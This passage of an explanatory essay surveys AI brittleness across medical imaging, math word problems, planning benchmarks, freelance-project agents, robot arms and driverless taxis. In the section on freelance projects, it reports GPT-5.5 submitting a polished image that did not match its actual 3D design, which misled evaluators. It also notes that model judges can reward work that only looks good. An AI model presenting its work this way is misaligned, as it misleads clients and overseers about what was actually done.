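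The best-supported common property is therefore that the training examples came with reliable answers and covered the range of inputs the system would meet. The number of examples needed depends on how much structure the designers can build in. Blind tests are also valuable, provided that they include data from new sources. On a test of only NIH and Mount Sinai patients, Zech and colleagues' network would have scored better by recognising the hospital.

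If coverage is what matters, medical programs should become less brittle as they train on images from more hospitals. Pathology, where programs examine tissue slides, is an early test. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all the large models it examined strongly encoded which medical centre a slide came from, partly because centres stain tissue differently. Their mistakes often involved confusing a slide with others from the same centre. A later comparison of 20 such models, summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), found that none was fully robust, but those with more training data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69). That fits the prediction, although the comparison does not separate the effect of more slides from the effect of more hospitals.

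## Whether reasoning, planning and robotics are following the same course

Developers could collect examples of most of the speech and pictures their systems would have to handle, but nobody can do that for unsolved mathematical problems, long projects or the inside of every kitchen. Language models have nevertheless become far less brittle in mathematics. Household robots are still brittle, and driverless taxis are less brittle than household robots but more so than language models doing mathematics.

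### Reworded school problems

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a test of whether language models can solve school arithmetic problems or have only memorized them. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions.

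Researchers added irrelevant clauses to math word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

The evidence about names and numbers was weaker than it looked. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated that part of the experiment with 20 of the models. Only eight showed a statistically significant change once the analysis accounted for the fact that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. The new versions also contained larger numbers, which explained part of the remaining effect. The researchers did not repeat the test of irrelevant clauses.

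*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) changed the questions more thoroughly. It kept the numbers, the calculation and the answer but replaced the story, so that a problem about a spreading plague might become one about a spreading rumour. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the original questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Paraphrase | New story | New names and numbers | New story, names and numbers |
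|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights) | −1.1 | −6.8 | −3.4 | −9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.0 | −3.9 | −3.3 | −8.0 |
| o3 | −0.2 | −3.4 | −2.2 | −8.7 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | −0.1 | −2.6 | −1.3 | −7.6 |

All 14 models in the study did worse on the new stories, counting GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 twice because each ran at two levels of effort. But selection caused part of the drops, because Singh and colleagues threw out many of the versions on which three other models agreed, to avoid easy questions. The newest model they tested was GPT-5.1, from November 2025.

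Irrelevant clauses still cause mistakes in some models. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) reports that they lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points when the clauses used the same numbers only as description, and did not fall measurably when they had no numbers, so the extra length was not the problem. *DAGGER* (2026) tested small models on problems in Bangla. One ordinary model's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0% when the problems contained distracting information. Models trained to reason at length before answering lost 14 to 20 points and wrote about five times as much text.

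On this evidence, simple rewording now barely affects the leading models. It is less clear whether irrelevant clauses still mislead them, because the tests of such clauses did not focus on the strongest models. Some schoolchildren would probably subtract the small kiwis too, so judging the models fairly would also require people's scores on the same questions.

### Puzzles with many moves

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on puzzles that researchers can make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the models' performance fell sharply beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves, and they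 then wrote less as the puzzle got harder. Giving them the full procedure did not help.

A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected that the experiment had tested whether models would write out a long list of moves. In its preliminary test, several leading models nearly always succeeded in writing a program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. The reply also pointed out that some of the study's other puzzles, about pairs of people crossing a river, had no solution.

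The original researchers then left out the impossible puzzles, but most models had already failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. That answer is too short for its length to explain the failure, so the reply is much more convincing about the Tower of Hanoi than about river crossing.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts the same problem several times. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely, so nobody has to write out a solution for the model to imitate.

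One common method compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are right. With one point for a right answer, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

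In 2026 models began to solve problems that no person had solved. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a new algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. An Anthropic model had produced the underlying proof. Computer scientists had assumed that the number of steps must grow roughly as n², but the new algorithm refutes this by needing only about n^1.9992. For a million numbers that saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors.

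In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

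The training data could not have contained solutions to these problems, so the proofs are excellent evidence that models can reason beyond familiar examples. They are weaker evidence of reliability, because the checker discards failed attempts. If a model fails 999 times and succeeds once, the theorem is still proved. Someone who asks a model for advice about a contract usually gets one attempt and has no checker. Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

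### Planning with disguised names

PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether models can find a series of actions that leads to a goal. In its best-known task, Blocksworld, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules but disguises the names. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which "stack" becomes "act3" and "on" becomes "pred7". A conventional planning program works equally well on both versions, because it uses only the rules.

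In 2024, ordinary language models solved fewer than 5% of the disguised problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 98% of the undisguised problems and 53% of the disguised ones. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% across four PlanBench sets, two of them disguised. Its scores varied by only about one percentage point between sets, so the disguise must have made little difference.

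Some recent models do less well. GPT-5.4 solved all the problems in three of the four sets when it worked within a system of cooperating agents, but it did much worse alone. GPT-5 mini averaged 77% alone, and its scores varied widely between sets.

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and 16 steps, while *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) used problems with up to 477 blocks and more than 1,000 steps. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 matched or beat every conventional planner on two kinds of task with repetitive actions. GPT-4.1, an older model without extended reasoning, solved 20 of the ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones.

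The original failure on PlanBench has therefore disappeared, at least in the best models. It was a slightly odd example of brittleness, since people would also find it harder to plan with "act3" and "pred7" than with blocks.

### How errors build up over many steps

A long task gives a system more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on a share e of its steps, notices a share c of its mistakes, and can undo a share r of those it notices. If any remaining mistake ruins the result and mistakes are independent, then over n steps

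chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − r × c))ⁿ

The table uses invented values, with a mistake on 1% of steps.

| Agent | Mistakes left per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never corrects itself | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Notices 90% and can undo them all | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| Notices 90% but can undo only half | 0.55% | 58% | 0.4% |

Over 100 steps, noticing mistakes more than doubles the chance of success, but much of that benefit disappears if half the mistakes are permanent. A programmer can undo a bad edit by restoring yesterday's version of the file, but some of a robot's mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone.

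Lean made the proof of the Riemann hypothesis an unusually favourable case. A first draft with one mistake per thousand lines would have contained 17,000 mistakes, but Lean's checker rejects any step that does not follow, and the model can try again without damaging anything.

### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, such as product animations, floor plans and web applications. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) puts the median time a professional needed per project at 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

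The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models account for only part of this increase. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision, which improved results, as expected from the calculation above. The agents also had up to 24 hours per project and a choice of more than 30 professional programs.

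The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that take people longer, although they should if errors simply accumulated. Either the agents correct enough of their mistakes or human hours are a poor measure of how many difficult steps an agent has to take. The second explanation is probably at least partly right, because agents finished some digital art in minutes but could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

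Some failures were also hard to spot. When asked for a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture that it had made separately with an image generator. An evaluator had to open the 3D model to discover that the two did not match. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. The judge had agreed with people about older AI models but overrated the newer ones.

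Success in office work varies widely between tasks. OpenAI (2026) estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

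Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested agents on its own employees' regular tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the available marks on average. In November Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of them met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

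Agents' performance on long projects does not yet meet the tests for cured brittleness. Agents now succeed on many unfamiliar projects without retraining, which they could not do a year earlier, but professionals completed all the projects in the index. The mismatched bathroom picture is also the kind of failure the third test is meant to catch.

### How robots learn from demonstrations

Most general-purpose robot systems now use vision-language-action models. Developers start with a network that has learned from pictures and text on the web. Then they train it on demonstrations, usually collected by having people steer a robot arm by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and the movements. The network learns to take an image and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and output the next small movement, typically as three numbers for position,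 three for rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper. The robot moves, takes a new picture and repeats the process.

Robot demonstrations are scarce because somebody has to perform each one. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, learned from about 970,000 demonstrations that many laboratories had pooled. CLIP learned from about 400 times as many captioned pictures, which people had already posted online for other reasons.

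Imitation also makes robots prone to compounding errors. The demonstrations mostly show people doing the task correctly, so a small slip can leave the robot in a position it has never encountered, where another slip is more likely. If a robot has a 1% chance per step of making its first mistake and never recovers, it is off course for an average of 0.53 steps in a 10-step task and 1.97 steps in a 20-step task, nearly four times as many for a task twice as long.

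### Moved cameras and changed instructions

LIBERO is a standard set of simulated household tasks for robot arms. OpenVLA succeeds at about 77% of them, and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version, at about 97%. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed one condition of the tasks at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent and includes a newer system, MCF-Proto, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

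| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8 | 56.4 | 69.7 |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5 | 31.9 | 66.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 | 98.3 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | 15.2 | 75.8 | 84.0 |
| Layout of objects | 28.5 | 74.2 | 82.1 |

Changes in lighting and background now do little harm to a robot's performance. Changes to the camera or the robot's starting position do more, because they alter the relation between the image and the correct movement. Most models describe movements in fixed room coordinates, so reaching for the same cup can require quite different coordinates. MCF-Proto instead describes movements relative to a local frame that it computes from the image, which explains why its gains were largest under these two kinds of change.

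Other recent models have the same weakness to varying degrees. *RoboSeed* (2026) describes one whose score fell from 96.8% on LIBERO to 80.0% on 10,030 altered versions. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the score of Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 fell from 63% to 29% as the camera moved further from its usual place.

GR00T-N1.7 was hardly affected by paraphrased instructions, but this can be a misleading sign of robustness. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) compares π0.5, a leading model from the company Physical Intelligence, with a reasoning model that learned by practising in simulation. Both trained on LIBERO before attempting a harder set of changes called LIBERO-Pro. The success rates, in per cent, were:

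| What changed | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | 95.8 | 73.3 |
| Appearance of the objects | 96.0 | 60.2 |
| Position of the objects | 20.8 | 57.5 |
| The task itself, in the same scene | 0.75 | 57.4 |

π0.5 did extremely well with reworded instructions and almost always failed when the instruction asked for something new. It had presumably learned which movements went with each scene and paid little attention to the words. This is shortcut learning again, like recognising cows by the grass. The reasoning model was less accurate on the easier changes but much more consistent, so it probably relied less on remembered movements. It still lost 36.5 points on LIBERO-Plus when the robot started from a different position.

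Robot arms are still brittle, even in simulation. Moving the camera can make them fail to pick up a bowl. A person steering the arm by remote control might need a few seconds to get used to the new view, but would seldom fail.

### Driverless taxis

Driving also requires long sequences of actions, and mistakes can be fatal. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reports that its taxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

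The first figure means about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,030. Serious crashes are rarer, so the comparison is less certain. Waymo's safety dashboard for the period to March implies about three, compared with an expected 50 for human drivers. There is too little evidence to compare deaths alone, since average American drivers would have had only about three over 270 million miles.

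Waymo's taxis more than pass the second test on safety, because they do better than people. They don't pass the first, because the company maps each new city, and the definition of a cure excludes that kind of local preparation. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in the data drove only on urban roads that the company had already mapped, and that more than 90% of the miles to March came from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

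Unusual events can also disrupt driving in a familiar city. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and a number of Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and too many did so at once. Stopped cars can block a junction, which could be dangerous if they delay an ambulance. Still, a car can usually stop when it is unsure, which makes many of its mistakes recoverable, whereas a robot carrying a patient has fewer safe ways to abandon its task.

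### What the trend can support

People who expect broader training to make robots less brittle can point to machine translation. Koehn and Knowles's translation systems were nearly useless on unfamiliar kinds of text in 2017, and broader training removed much of that weakness. Many of today's robot models have likewise trained on a narrow range of scenes. A simulator can show the same kitchen from thousands of camera positions, and checkable rewards let a model learn from its own attempts when demonstrations are scarce. In an early sign that this approach can work, the reasoning model that practised in simulation succeeded at 57% of the changed tasks, on which π0.5 almost always failed.

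Recent forecasts are also a reason not to assume that AI reasoning will stay brittle. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, had given AI a 10% chance of solving another of mathematics' Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026.

The opposing view is that acting in an open world is a different kind of problem. A robot's mistakes change the situation it has to deal with next, whereas a speech recogniser's mistakes don't change what the speaker says. Any simulator may omit the rare situations that matter most because its designers did not think of them, and robots trained in it would then share the weakness of expert systems. Simulators also model contact imperfectly, so a grip that works on a virtual towel may fail on a wet one. Much ordinary work also has no reliable checker. When developers use another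 model as the judge, they may train agents to produce work that only looks good, such as an attractive picture of a bathroom that has not been properly designed.

Waymo's taxis handle millions of journeys, so the need to act is not a convincing obstacle by itself. The objections about rare situations and unreliable checking are stronger. If they are right, progress in mathematics is weak evidence of progress in housework, because a proof checker is exact while a simulated kitchen only approximates a real one. Agents should also improve faster at programming, where tests catch many mistakes, than at work that a client has to judge by eye.

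The Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which counts somewhat against that last prediction, because many of its projects involve design, animation or video and no program could grade the results reliably. For robots, the comparable evidence would be a model that trains mainly in simulation and then does nearly as well in homes it has never seen, with no new demonstrations and no engineer to adjust the camera.
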